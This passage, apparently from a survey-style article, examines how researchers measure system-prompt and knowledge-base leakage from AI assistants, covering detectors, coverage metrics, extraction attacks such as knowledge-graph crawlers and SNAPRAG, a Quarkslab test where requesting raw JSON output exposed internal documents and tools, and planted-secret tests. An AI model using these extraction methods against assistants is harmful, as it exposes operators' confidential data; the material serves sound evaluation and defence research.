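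The paper does not report precision separately for instructions and documents, so the totals for each component cannot be corrected for false alarms. The commercial models' first-message totals differ by only three percentage points. If most of the false alarms came from documents, that difference could disappear or reverse.

### When quoting a document is not a leak

The GPT-4 judge defined a leak differently from the Rouge-L rule. Its instructions were to flag a reply that contained the task instructions or excerpts from both documents, but not one that merely answered the question from the documents. Excerpts from both documents counted as a leak because GPT-4 had written each question from one document, so an answer should not need the other. Some of the disagreement between the two detectors may therefore come from their definitions.

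For the bicycle shop's question about the helmet, the software retrieved a paragraph of the returns policy and a staff note on spotting crash damage. Quoting the policy word for word would be a good answer, but quoting the staff note would probably disclose something the shop wanted to keep private. Both replies might score 1.00 on Rouge-L recall for the chunk they quote. The system prompt seldom poses this problem, because customers rarely need its exact wording.

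Ground truth for documents therefore has to include both the text and what the assistant may show to each user. The definition in *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) marks part of the document store as sensitive and counts a verbatim leak only when the output reproduces text from that part. In the paper's example, a user who isn't trying to extract anything asks a medical assistant about the side effects of radiation therapy, and the reply includes identifiable details of a patient from a confidential record. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, also distinguishes between leakage that arises from a system's own workings and manipulation by an attacker. An attack success rate does not measure leakage of the first kind, because testers compute it only from attacks.

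Marking documents as sensitive takes work, and whether a document is sensitive can depend on the user. A shop assistant may need the crash-damage note that a customer should not see. The judge's rule about the second document takes less work, but it can count a disclosure where there is none, because some questions need two documents. It can also miss a real disclosure, because sometimes the one relevant document is the confidential one.

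A system that uses its documents well may also be more likely to recite them. *LeakDojo* compared six models in several RAG designs and had a language model rate their *faithfulness*, meaning how well the retrieved chunks supported their answers. Across three document collections, the more faithful systems tended to leak more under attack. Adding a component that summarised the chunks before they reached the model greatly reduced leakage, but it also reduced faithfulness. The link between faithfulness and leakage is a correlation, and a faithful answer is not necessarily a leak, but the results suggest that a developer could lower a leakage score by making the assistant's answers worse. A tester should therefore report answer quality as well.

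### What a baseline of ordinary questions would add

Researchers can estimate how much of the measured overlap comes from normal use by asking the same questions without requesting hidden text, while keeping the retrieved documents and the detector the same. If $q$ is the share of replies that the detector flags under attack and $b$ is the share it flags after ordinary questions, then $q - b$ estimates how much the attack increased the flagged share.

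The detector found document leaks in 28.3% of GPT-3.5's first replies and instruction leaks in almost none. If the detector had also flagged document leaks in 25% of replies to ordinary questions, the attack would have added only about three percentage points, whereas with a rate of 1% it would account for nearly all of the leakage. Both baselines are hypothetical, and the published results do not show which is closer to the truth.

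Agarwal and colleagues collected suitable replies in two versions of their smaller test, where the first message contained only the question. They report the leakage rate for the second message of those conversations but not for the first.

The difference between $q$ and $b$ would still not separate harmful disclosures from harmless ones. Both rates could include private text, as with the patient's record, and subtracting the baseline would remove those leaks from the result. A report should therefore give both rates. An attack can also distract a model from answering the question. The model would then quote less of the relevant document than usual, and the difference would understate the attack's effect.

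*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial baseline for system prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, replies to attacks had an average Rouge-L recall of 0.53 against the hidden prompt. Replies to benign messages averaged 0.18, even though the benign questions came from a general-knowledge collection. A reply can evidently share almost a fifth of a prompt's tokens, in order, without an attack. That is far below a cut-off of 0.90, but it makes an average score of 0.18 weak evidence of a leak. The averages do not show how many benign replies crossed a given cut-off.

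### Testing both components on newer models

*LeakDojo* provides newer results for documents alone, using its cut-off of 0.5. With a collection of scientific abstracts, one attack succeeded on 99.5% of queries to GPT-5.1 but only 2.8% of queries to DeepSeek V3. Another attack succeeded on 13.0% and 99.8%, respectively. A tester using only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the models.

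The choice of cut-off usually had little effect on the scores in these tests. When *LeakDojo* varied it from 0.3 to 0.9, one attack's score on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, stayed at about 52% for the scientific abstracts. The paper attributes this to models usually copying whole chunks when they comply and almost nothing when they refuse. There were exceptions, such as a different attack on company emails, which scored 24.8% at the lowest cut-off and 12.0% at the highest.

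Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested system prompts and retrieved documents separately on eleven open-weight models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Their method, LeakGauge, tries to recognise an attack before the model replies. It adds a short sentence to the end of the input, in which the model announces that it will disclose the hidden text. The model does not have to write this sentence. The software only records how probable the model finds each token of it:

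$$\ell_t = \log P(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the input and $z_t$ is token $t$ of the added sentence. A very small neural network turns these values into a risk score between 0 and 1. The idea is that an attack makes the announcement more plausible as a continuation, even if the model would go on to refuse.

The researchers trained and tested the network with 83 attack templates, 212 system prompts and 950 sets of five retrieved chunks. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen benign message. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For attacks and hidden texts absent from the training data, AUROC ranged from 0.944 to 0.991 for system prompts and from 0.965 to 0.999 for documents. It was higher for documents than for system prompts in nine of the eleven models.

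These figures measure how well the network learned to tell attacks from benign messages, so they do not show whether documents leak more or less often than system prompts. An attack counts as correctly detected whether the model refuses it or recites everything, which means two applications could have the same AUROC and very different leakage rates. An outside tester could not normally use the method, because it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens in its input.

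There is some evidence that the risk score is related to actual disclosure. The researchers found that the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B differed between attacks that leaked text and attacks that did not. Pushing the model towards the leaking state generally raised both the risk score and the amount of hidden text in its replies. They report this only for system prompts and one model.

LeakGauge's document tests are also close to what a baseline needs. The researchers made each attack by adding a leakage request to a question and leaving the five retrieved chunks unchanged. Scoring the replies with and without the request would let them estimate how much copying it caused.

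### An assistant that kept its system prompt

Separate scores can also expose a leak that a test of the system prompt would miss. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised test by the security company Quarkslab of a customer's support assistant, which was not yet in public use. The testers made more than 200 attempts and never obtained the system prompt. The first 129 attempts used many techniques, but all of them asked the assistant about itself, and they produced nothing.

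The testers then asked the assistant to give its answers in a structured data format, instead of asking for information about the assistant. The first attempt failed, but the second worked. The assistant eventually disclosed retrieved documents, including internal procedures for support staff, along with their metadata. It also revealed its tools and the arguments it passed to them, how its agents were arranged, and the output of a classifier that screened messages for safety.

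El Yadini's explanation is that the assistant was protected by a rule in the system prompt, which reacted to the user's request and did not check the reply's contents. A customer's question about an insurance claim looks legitimate in any format. To demonstrate this without exposing the client, Quarkslab built an imitation assistant for an invented health insurer, using GPT-4.1 mini and four fictional procedures. El Yadini says this simpler version shows the mechanism but not the success rates of the original test. Testing one assistant also can't show how common the weakness is.

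Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey of 1,200 applications counted only leaks of the system prompt, and by that rule this assistant would be secure. Under Agarwal and colleagues' scheme, a reply that reproduced the retrieved documents would get the label KD. Tool arguments and classifier output would have no label, because the scheme has only two components.

A tester can record a separate result for each component and note which components appeared in the same reply. Using a label for every combination would soon become unmanageable, since five components have 32 possible combinations. For the Quarkslab assistant, the tester would record successful extraction of documents, tool calls, agent structure and classifier output, but no leak of the system prompt. The record should also include the number and kind of attempts behind each result, because someone who stopped after 129 attempts on this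 assistant would have recorded no leaks.

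## Measuring how much of a whole knowledge base has leaked

To measure how much of a document store has leaked, a tester has to count each leaked chunk once and divide by the number of chunks in the store. A test that records only whether an assistant discloses its documents doesn't measure this, and neither does a count of successful replies, because a rival who extracts the same note a hundred times has a hundred successes. If the bicycle shop's assistant recites one staff note, the shop has lost that note, but a rival who sends hundreds of questions and keeps every new passage may end up with most of the shop's store and could run his own assistant on it. An attacker who has only the assistant's replies must collect the store piece by piece, but when a platform releases the original files, as OpenAI's GPTs did, a single download can give him everything.

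### Fetching chunks and repeating them

Extraction from a RAG system has two stages, and either can limit the attack. The software first fetches chunks related to the attacker's query, and the model then repeats all, some or none of their text. A rival who asks only about helmets will get only chunks about helmets, even if the model copies them in full. If he asks about everything the shop sells but the model doesn't repeat any of the text, he gets nothing.

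*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in February 2026, defines separate measures for the two stages. Let $R_t$ be the set of chunks that the software fetches for query $t$, $A_t$ the reply, and $D^*$ the set of chunks the attacker wants, which may be the whole store. *Retrieval effectiveness* is the number of different wanted chunks fetched over $T$ queries, divided by the total number of fetches, including repeats:

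$$E_R = \frac{|(R_1 \cup \cdots \cup R_T) \cap D^*|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |R_t|}.$$

*Generation effectiveness* measures how closely the replies resemble the fetched chunks:

$$E_G = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \psi(A_t, R_t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |R_t|},$$

where $\psi$ adds up a similarity score for each chunk fetched for the query. The score can be Rouge-L or the cosine similarity of embeddings. *Combined effectiveness* has the same form as $E_R$, but its numerator includes only chunks whose similarity score exceeds a cut-off. The attack success rate is the share of queries that meet two conditions: the software fetched at least one wanted chunk, and a language model judged the reply informative.

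Suppose the shop's knowledge base has 1,000 chunks and an attacker who wants all of them sends 100 queries. The software fetches five chunks per query, or 500 in total. Because of repeats, these include only 300 different chunks, and the model reproduces 240 of them. Ninety-five of the queries succeed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95 / 100 queries | 95% |
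| Generation effectiveness | Similarity scores totalling 410 (assumed) / 500 fetches | 82% |
| Retrieval effectiveness | 300 / 500 fetches | 60% |
| Combined effectiveness | 240 / 500 fetches | 48% |
| Coverage of the store | 240 / 1,000 chunks | 24% |

Only the last row shows how much of the store the attacker has. When she wants the whole store, $T$ queries that each fetch $k$ chunks from a store of $N$ give

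$$\text{coverage} = \text{combined effectiveness} \times \frac{Tk}{N}.$$

If the store had 100,000 chunks and everything else stayed the same, coverage would fall to 0.24% and the other four figures would not change.

Some repeats are unavoidable. Even if the software picked five chunks at random for each query, 100 queries would fetch only about $1000\,(1 - 0.995^{100}) \approx 394$ different chunks, a retrieval effectiveness of 79%. The attacker's 60% should therefore be compared with 79% rather than 100%.

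The success rate is also a poor measure of leakage because a customer who asks about returning a helmet and gets a helpful answer meets both conditions for a successful attack. Coverage is flawed because it gives every chunk equal weight. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 chunks are confidential notes, an attacker who extracts only those gets everything the shop wanted to hide, yet coverage is just 2%. A tester who knows which chunks are confidential should also report coverage of those alone.

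### An early result from the GPT Store

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) achieved a perfect success rate but very low coverage. In March 2024 they attacked 25 GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine. All 25 disclosed stored text, 17 after one query and the other eight after two. Each query extracted about 750 words on average.

The researchers then measured the *reconstruction rate*, the total length of the distinct extracted chunks divided by the length of the original text. They sent 100 queries to each of two GPTs. One held the Harry Potter novels, and they tried to reconstruct the first, which has 77,000 words. The other held 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles totaling 1,569,000 words. The rate rose with the number of queries and reached 41.73% for the novel and 3.22% for the articles.

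The second attack extracted more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000, but the novel's extraction rate was 13 times as high because the novel is so much shorter. The questions for the novel were also written to cover every chapter, while those for the articles were more general.

These results describe earlier versions of GPTs, because OpenAI has since replaced the models behind them. More recent work has tested newer models on document stores that the researchers set up themselves.

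### Testing each stage on newer models

*LeakDojo* (May 2026) compares six published attacks, each limited to 200 queries. It tests six models on four document collections and another eight models on one collection. *Retrieval coverage* is the number of different chunks fetched, as a share of the most that 200 queries could fetch. The *trigger rate* is the share of queries for which the reply copies at least one chunk. Overall leakage is the number of different chunks copied, as a share of the same maximum. It is often close to the product of the other two:

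$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{retrieval coverage} \times \text{trigger rate}.$$

| Queries | Model | Documents | Retrieval coverage | Trigger rate | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on keywords from replies | Gemini 3 Flash | Company emails | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Fixed, from web text | Gemini 3 Flash | Company emails | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
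| Fixed, from web text | Qwen3-235B | Company emails | 87.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| From the IKEA attack | DeepSeek V3 | Financial texts | 61.1% | 71.8% | 43.9% | 22.9% |

In the second and third rows, the same attack fetched almost the same share of chunks, but Gemini copied most of them and Qwen almost none. The difference therefore arose in the second stage. Another test varied that stage by pairing each attack's queries with each of the six requests to copy text. On a smaller Qwen model, the fixed queries had a retrieval coverage of about 38% with every request, but leakage rose from 18.8% with their original request to 37.9% with the most effective one.

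The last row shows where the approximation fails. A query counts towards the trigger rate even if the reply copies only one of the chunks retrieved for it, so the product is too high when replies copy some chunks and omit others. The row's IKEA results also do not show what ordinary questions can extract. IKEA was designed to use ordinary-looking questions, but *LeakDojo* added an overt request for verbatim text to them.

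The leakage figures are also percentages of the maximum number of documents the queries could fetch, not of the whole store. Judging by the published settings, the software fetched five documents per query, so 200 queries could fetch at most 1,000. The 88.3% in the first row is therefore about 883 of 577,401 emails, or 0.15% of the collection. The same attack on the same model scored only 50.1% on a medical collection, but that collection has 3,633 documents, so the attacker obtained about 14% of it, a share about 90 times as large.

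More queries increase coverage, but with diminishing returns. In a longer test, the keyword attack covered 30.4% after 500 queries, 62.7% after 2,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last 1,000 queries added only 1.5 percentage points.

### A crawler that looks for gaps

Later queries add less because they increasingly fetch chunks that the attacker already has. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, therefore treat extraction as a problem of choosing queries that overlap as little as possible. If $C$ is the set of chunks fetched so far and $R(q)$ the set that query $q$ would fetch, the expected gain from $q$ is

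$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|C \cup R(q)| - |C|\,\big].$$

An attacker who always sends the query with the highest expected gain provably reaches, on average, at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the coverage that the best possible strategy would achieve with the same number of queries. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that the expected gain from any given query never increases as the attacker's collection grows.

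A real attacker can't calculate this gain, because she doesn't see which chunks the software fetches. The researchers' attack, a crawler published in January 2026, estimates the gain from a *knowledge graph*, a network of the things mentioned in the replies and the relations between them. After each reply, a language model adds any new facts to the graph, and the crawler looks for gaps. If the graph showed who supplies four of the bicycle shop's helmets but not a fifth, the crawler might next ask who makes the fifth. The mathematical guarantee does not extend to the crawler, because it works from estimates.

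The crawler gathers facts through questions that an ordinary user might ask, and never asks for verbatim text. Yao and colleagues call such attacks *implicit*, and call those that openly request the stored text *explicit*. They compared the crawler with IKEA, another implicit attack, and RAG-Thief, an explicit attack that builds new queries by continuing the text it has already extracted. They tested four collections of 1,000 documents with each of four models and allowed 1,000 queries per test. Average coverage was 66.8% for the crawler, 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief.

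RAG-Thief extracted nothing from any collection when the model was GPT-4o-mini, while the crawler covered between 46.5% and 79.9%. A language model instructed to detect malicious intent flagged only 1.07% of the crawler's queries. All four target models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But getting better at refusing requests for verbatim text does not by itself make a model better at resisting extraction through ordinary questions.

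Yao and colleagues count a document as covered if the software fetched it for a query that the assistant answered, which differs from the measure used in the bicycle-shop example. The software normally fetched ten documents per query, and an answer might use only one, so the attacker may have learned much less than 66.8% of the store. In one collection, fetching 20 documents per query instead of five raised coverage from about 28% to over 60%, but some of the additional documents may have contributed nothing to the replies.

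A more practical test suggests that this matters. The researchers built substitute assistants from the replies each attack had obtained and gave them about 2,000 questions per document collection. These are the results for a collection of scientific papers.

| Attack | Coverage of the store | Questions the substitute answered |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| IKEA | 51.3% | 1.8% |
| Crawler | 66.1% | 38.1% |

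IKEA covered almost ten times as much of the store as RAG-Thief, but its substitute answered fewer questions. The test counts any response other than a refusal as an answer, so some answers may have been wrong. Even so, it comes closer than coverage to measuring what a rival would gain.

### Copying most of a small store

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) returns to explicit requests. The attack makes new queries from chunks it has already extracted. It replaces parts of a chunk until an embedding model on the attacker's computer places the altered text far from the original and from earlier queries. The altered text usually keeps enough of its subject to retrieve related chunks the attacker has not yet seen. The attack sends the most unusual queries first and discards near-duplicates. Unlike the crawler, it does not need a language model to write its queries.

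The researchers measure the *extraction rate*, the share of the store's documents for which the attacker holds a text with a Rouge-L F-score above 0.5. This rate therefore counts only text that the model repeated. They tested five systems, each with 1,000 documents. With 2,000 queries, SNAPRAG extracted 69.7%, 68.5% and 79.3% of the first three stores. With 1,000 queries, it extracted 92.1% and 96.9% of the other two. The best competing attack scored between 7.7 and 19.9 percentage points lower. SNAPRAG needed between 208 and 997 queries to extract half of a store, depending on the system.

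These rates are very high, but they come from tests on small stores and small models, which dated from 2024 and had at most eight billion parameters. *LeakDojo*'s results for newer models suggest that changing the model can greatly reduce how much an explicit attack extracts.

### Why verbatim scores understate ordinary questions

Suppose the bicycle shop's staff note on crash damage lists three signs that a helmet has been in an accident. A customer asks whether the shop would accept a helmet with a cracked shell, then one with a compressed lining, then one with a bent buckle. Each time, the assistant explains in its own words why the shop would not. The customer now knows the substance of the note, but the note would still count as secure under the extraction rate, because no reply contains enough of its wording to pass a Rouge-L cut-off of 0.5.

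Coşğun and colleagues ran the crawler on their own test systems and scored both attacks in two ways. Each attack had 1,000 queries.

| Test system | Crawler, extraction rate | Crawler, coverage | SNAPRAG, extraction rate | SNAPRAG, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| B | 1.0% | 63.9% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| C | 0.4% | 38.4% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| D | 0.2% | 73.4% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
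| E | 0.5% | 84.1% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

SNAPRAG's two scores are almost equal because the models usually copied whatever the software fetched. The crawler's coverage ranges from 38% to 84% of the documents, but its extraction rate never exceeds 1%. Coverage includes documents that the software fetched but the model may not have used, so the amount the crawler learned probably lies between the two scores.

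The coverage figures also vary between studies. For systems D and E, Coşğun and colleagues measured coverage of 73.4% and 84.1%. Yao and colleagues measured 49.4% and 66.1% for the crawler in two tests with the same model, embedding model and document collections. Each group used 1,000 documents from much larger collections, and a different selection may explain part of the gap.

The February benchmark also gives ordinary questions very low verbatim scores. On Chinese and Vietnamese medical texts, IKEA's generation effectiveness by Rouge-L was 0.23% and 1.98%, compared with 53.35% and 98.99% for an explicit attack. Some of this difference may come from the scoring method. When an attack asks for verbatim text, the benchmark compares each part of the reply with its own chunk and adds up the scores. For other attacks, it joins all the fetched chunks and compares them with the reply once. Read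 literally, the formula then divides this single score by the number of chunks, so with five chunks per query, even a perfect copy could score no more than 20%.

Researchers disagree about whether asking ordinary questions counts as extraction. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such questions from its definition of knowledge-base reconstruction because the text they yield is much less faithful to the original. That makes sense if the owner mainly wants to protect the wording, as a textbook publisher would. It makes less sense if the owner wants to keep facts from a rival, such as which supplier the bicycle shop uses and what it pays, because the rival can use those facts without the original wording.

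Ordinary use also adds to coverage because, as Xie and colleagues note, a legitimate answer and a leak may differ only in the user's intent. A thousand honest customers asking one question each might together reach as much of the shop's knowledge base as the crawler does. Testers should calculate coverage separately for each user and compare an attacker's coverage with that of an ordinary customer who asks the same number of questions.

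### When the size of the store is unknown

Calculating coverage requires knowing the size of the store. Coşğun and colleagues point out that an attacker with black-box access doesn't know it, so she can't calculate what share she has taken. If she has collected 600 different chunks, she might have 60% of a store of 1,000 or 0.1% of a store of 600,000. To measure coverage as Yao and colleagues do, a tester also needs the software's record of which chunks it fetched. The researchers had both because they built the test systems. An outside tester of a commercial product would need the operator to supply both.

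A store is not necessarily nearly exhausted when new queries stop producing new chunks, because the attack may be searching the same part of the store again. On a collection of COVID-19 research, IKEA's coverage rose only from 16.1% after 1,000 queries to 19.6% after 5,000, while the crawler reached 70% of the same collection in 4,040 queries.

A tester could also estimate the size of the store from the overlap between two separate runs, as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and recatching animals. If each run collects 200 chunks and 40 appear in both, the estimate is $200 \times 200 / 40 = 1{,}000$ chunks. The method assumes that the software is equally likely to fetch any chunk. If both runs draw mostly on the same subjects, they will share more chunks than this assumption predicts, making the estimated store too small and the estimated coverage too high. Without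 knowing the true size, the tester can reliably report only how many different chunks she collected and how many queries she needed.

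## Telling a real leak from an invented one

Counting the chunks an attacker has collected makes sense only if the chunks are real, but a model can invent hidden text. Suppose a rival asks the bicycle shop's assistant for its instructions and gets "You are a friendly assistant for a bicycle shop. Be polite, accurate and concise." The shop never wrote those sentences, but the rival cannot tell, because it has no copy of the real prompt and the reply looks like many prompts that developers write.

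The best way to tell a real leak from an invented one is to compare the model's reply with the true text, obtained from another source. When that is impossible, researchers usually check whether several replies agree, assuming that they will match if the model is copying a text and vary if it is inventing one. Agreement is much weaker evidence, but most claims about commercial products depend on it.

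### Prompts that the tester wrote

A tester who builds the application herself knows every word of the hidden text, so she can tell which sentences a reply copied, left out or added. But she is testing her own imitation of a product, which may lack the real product's filters and tools.

Even when the real prompt is known, a match can be a coincidence. If the hidden prompt tells the model to be helpful and honest, a model that describes its usual habits will produce similar words without drawing on the prompt. This weakens one of the tests by Zheng and colleagues. To study defences on four models, they built each model's "true" prompt from the identity and guidelines that JustAsk, their automated attack, had earlier extracted from that model. A reply that repeated the model's usual account of itself would therefore have resembled the true prompt. Sending the same requests to the models without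 a prompt would have measured this effect, but Zheng and colleagues report no such comparison. The bicycle shop's prompt would make a better test, because a model has no other source for the name Pedal or the £15 voucher.

### A planted secret

A random string is better still, because no model could produce it by describing itself. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, from November 2026, reports a large test of this kind, called Nevan. The researchers gave each model a system prompt containing a random string of 16 letters and digits and an order never to reveal it. A human researcher steered an AI agent that tried to obtain the string through ordinary user messages. Only an exact match counted as a leak. There are $62^{16}$ such strings, or about $4.8 \times 10^{28}$, so a model could not realistically have guessed the right one.

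All the models guarded the same string. To stop the agent from passing it from one model to the next, the researchers' software removed it from every reply before the agent saw the reply. The software also recorded every exchange in a database, and the researchers reviewed the transcripts to check that the agent had not cheated.

The list of targets, fixed on 6 October 2026, held 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes messages to many companies' models.

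| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Disclosed the string | 296 |
| Did not disclose it | 50 |
| Could not be tested with text messages | 17 |

The agent obtained the string from 296 models on the list, which is 82% of the list, or 86% of the models the researchers could test. It also obtained the string from four models released after that date, for a total of 300.

The 50 models that did not disclose the secret string include recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A late stage of about 2,700 conversations, aimed mainly at models that had not yet leaked, produced only one more leak. But the researchers used a single kind of agent, and they stress that a failed attack does not prove a model robust. A successful attack proves that the model disclosed the string at least once, but not how often it would do so, because the researchers did not repeat their attempts systematically. Exact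 matching also missed partial and paraphrased leaks. Models might also be less likely to disclose a password or a medical record than a string with no stated purpose.

Zheng and colleagues initially put secrets in their own test prompts but dropped them, partly because the secrets "proved impractical to extract". Nevan's agent later obtained such a string from two of the same four models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so at least those two were capable of disclosing one. JustAsk may be better at getting the gist of a prompt than its exact text, which would make its results harder to verify.

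The bicycle shop could run this test on its live assistant by adding a different random string to the system prompt and each document. If one of the strings appeared in the assistant's output, the shop would know which component had leaked. An outside tester cannot add these strings, so she needs another source for the true text.

### Published prompts

Companies sometimes publish a prompt, so outsiders can check an extracted version against it. Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and compared it with the version that Anthropic's Amanda Askell had posted about a week earlier. Most of it matched, apart from small differences in translation. The extraction lacked three published sentences about controversial views, stereotyping and contested topics, and it included a sentence, absent from the published version, about being unable to open links or videos.

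Extractions through several languages differed from the published prompt in the same ways, so the researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. The published text can't confirm this, so the comparison supports only the sentences that appear in both versions.

A published prompt can also enter a model's training data, so a model that outputs text that has been on the web for months may be reproducing it from training instead of from its current input. A tester can reduce this risk by looking for details that changed after publication. The Claude extraction contained the date of the conversation, 13 March 2024, which no earlier web page would have supplied in that form.

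### Platform records and invented files

The list of knowledge files that OpenAI's server sent to the browser can serve as ground truth. Shen and colleagues asked the GPTs to list their files, extracted the titles from the replies with a pattern-matching program, and compared them with the server's list.

| Code Interpreter | Files | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 4,515 | 0.842 | 0.879 |
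| Off | 2,005 | 0.654 | 0.676 |

Some GPTs listed only part of what they held, and others named files that did not exist. The rows probably differ because a GPT with Code Interpreter can run a program that reads the file names from the folder, while a GPT without it has to rely on the text in its input. Recall equals accuracy in both rows, which suggests that the researchers averaged the scores over categories, so the precision figures may not be the simple share of named files that were real.

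Earlier researchers had usually counted any reply with a file name or file contents as a successful attack. Su and colleagues, for example, reported a success rate of 41.2% on 1,000 GPTs but had no ground truth to check it against. The new results make it unsafe to treat a file name in a reply as proof that the file exists, though they do not show how far off the 41.2% figure was. Shen and colleagues did not attempt the same check for system prompts because they had no ground truth for them.

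### Confirmation from the developer

A developer knows what she wrote, so her confirmation is almost as good as the text itself. Microsoft's statement about Bing Chat settled whether that leak was real. In their survey of 1,200 applications, Yang and colleagues asked for confirmation from the 368 developers whose contact details they could find. Many of those who replied were surprised that users could obtain their prompts. Some removed personal information or cancelled leaked credentials, including the developer of the travel-planning application whose mapping key had leaked. Cancelling a key is good evidence that the leak was real, because an invented key would not need to be cancelled.

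The paper does not report how many developers confirmed the extracted text. Since it counts 1,064 applications as leaking, most of those findings probably rest on the second check, which does not involve the developer.

### Seven replies out of ten

For the second check, Yang and colleagues sent each attack query to an application ten times. If the suspected prompt appeared with consistent meaning in at least seven replies, two researchers read the conversations separately. The case counted as a leak only if both agreed.

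This should eliminate inventions that change from one reply to the next, but not stable ones. If an application produces a suspected prompt with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it passes the first part of the check is

$$\Pr(X \geq 7) = \sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

The check can err in both directions. An invented prompt that appears in 80% of replies would pass 88% of the time, while a genuine leak that appears in half of them would pass only 17% of the time. Repeating one query is also less informative than trying different ones, because the query may suggest the answer. If a rival asks for an assistant's "role, rules and tone", ten replies may all use those three headings whatever the prompt contains.

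The reviewers can catch some of these errors. A prompt that names an unusual tool or contains a credential is less likely to be invented than one that tells the model to be polite. But the reviewers cannot compare the prompt with the original, and a developer may have planted a false one. Yang and colleagues list decoys among the existing defences. A decoy is a conspicuous, harmless instruction that attackers will find before the real ones. An application with a good decoy might reveal it in all ten replies, and both reviewers might accept it as real.

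A tester could also check whether the recovered text predicts the application's behaviour. If the rival's text mentions a £15 voucher, he can complain about an order and see whether the assistant offers one. An offer would support the claim that the prompt mentions the voucher, but not that the recovered wording is exact or that the rest of the text is real.

### A trained estimate of confidence

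Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to judge whether an extraction was genuine. They attacked prompts they already knew and made 16,000 training examples from the results. Each example contained all the extractions of one prompt in a random order, and DeBERTa learned to predict what share of the true prompt's tokens appeared in whichever came first. For an extraction $e_i$, the confidence estimate is

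$$P(e_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(e_i \mid \pi(e_{j \neq i}))\big],$$

where $f$ is DeBERTa's prediction, $e_{j \neq i}$ are the other extractions and $\pi$ is a random ordering of them. In practice the researchers averaged over eight orderings. They then took the extraction with the highest estimate as their guess, and treated an estimate above 0.9 as a sign of success.

On test prompts that DeBERTa had not seen, more than 90% of the guesses above that level were correct for five of the models shown, and 80% were correct for Alpaca-7B. These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier, and they partly reflect how easily those models leaked. The attack recovered about 95% of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model, so even accepting every guess would have been right about 95% of the time.

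The same estimator could do much worse on a well-defended service, where real leaks are rare. If only one in ten extractions were genuine, and the estimator accepted 90% of the genuine ones and 20% of the invented ones, 33% of those it accepted would be genuine. Anyone using such an estimator on current applications would need to retrain it and test it on prompts that rarely leak.

For commercial products, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They extracted text in several languages, translated it back into English, and were "somewhat confident" in the result if the versions agreed. Google's Bard produced similar texts in German, Spanish, French and Dutch, each introducing Bard as a Google language model trained on a great deal of data and listing things it could write, such as poems and emails. This description may have come from Bard's hidden prompt, but Bard might also have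 learned it in training.

### JustAsk's consistency score

JustAsk relies on the same idea for its results on 41 commercial models. Zheng and colleagues compare replies by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The *consistency score* averages two comparisons:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(e_{s,1}, e_{s,2}) + \cos(e_{s}, e_{s'})\big].$$

Here $e_{s,1}$ and $e_{s,2}$ are embeddings of two replies obtained with the same tactic $s$, and $e_s$ and $e_{s'}$ are embeddings of replies obtained with different tactics. An extraction counts as successful if $C$ is at least 0.7.

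All 41 models passed. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts, and the lowest of the 41 scores was 0.715, so the perfect result depends heavily on that choice. The pass rate would have been 90.2% at a threshold of 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% at 0.85. Five models scored below 0.7 when the tactics differed, which is the more demanding comparison, but passed because their replies to a single tactic were similar enough to raise their average.

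The published scores also conflict with the researchers' account of how they obtained them. In a note to the full results, the researchers say they recorded same-tactic scores for two models and different-tactic scores for 32, but the table gives both scores for all 41. They also say that MiniMax M2.1 needed only one attempt and no further validation, although calculating $C$ requires at least three replies.

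Zheng and colleagues support the score by reporting that it had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt when they knew the prompt. They do not say how many measurements this covers. The correlation means that the two numbers rose together, but they need not have been equal. Every model in these tests had a prompt to disclose, so the result can't show what the score would be for a model with none. If the tests used the prompts built from earlier extractions, as seems likely, a model's usual description of itself could have raised both the score and the similarity.

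The researchers also sorted the 41 extractions by quality.

| Quality | What the model disclosed | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Actual prompt text with its markup | 2% (one model, Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Strong paraphrase | Specific rules and an order of priority | 29% |
| Weak paraphrase | The model's identity and general principles | 68% |

A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that JustAsk recovered 70% of a prompt, or any of its wording. In the researchers' worked example, two replies that many assistants could have written have a similarity of 0.891. One states that the model's principles "include being helpful, harmless, and honest", and the other expresses the same ideas in different words.

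### Quoting a prompt or describing oneself

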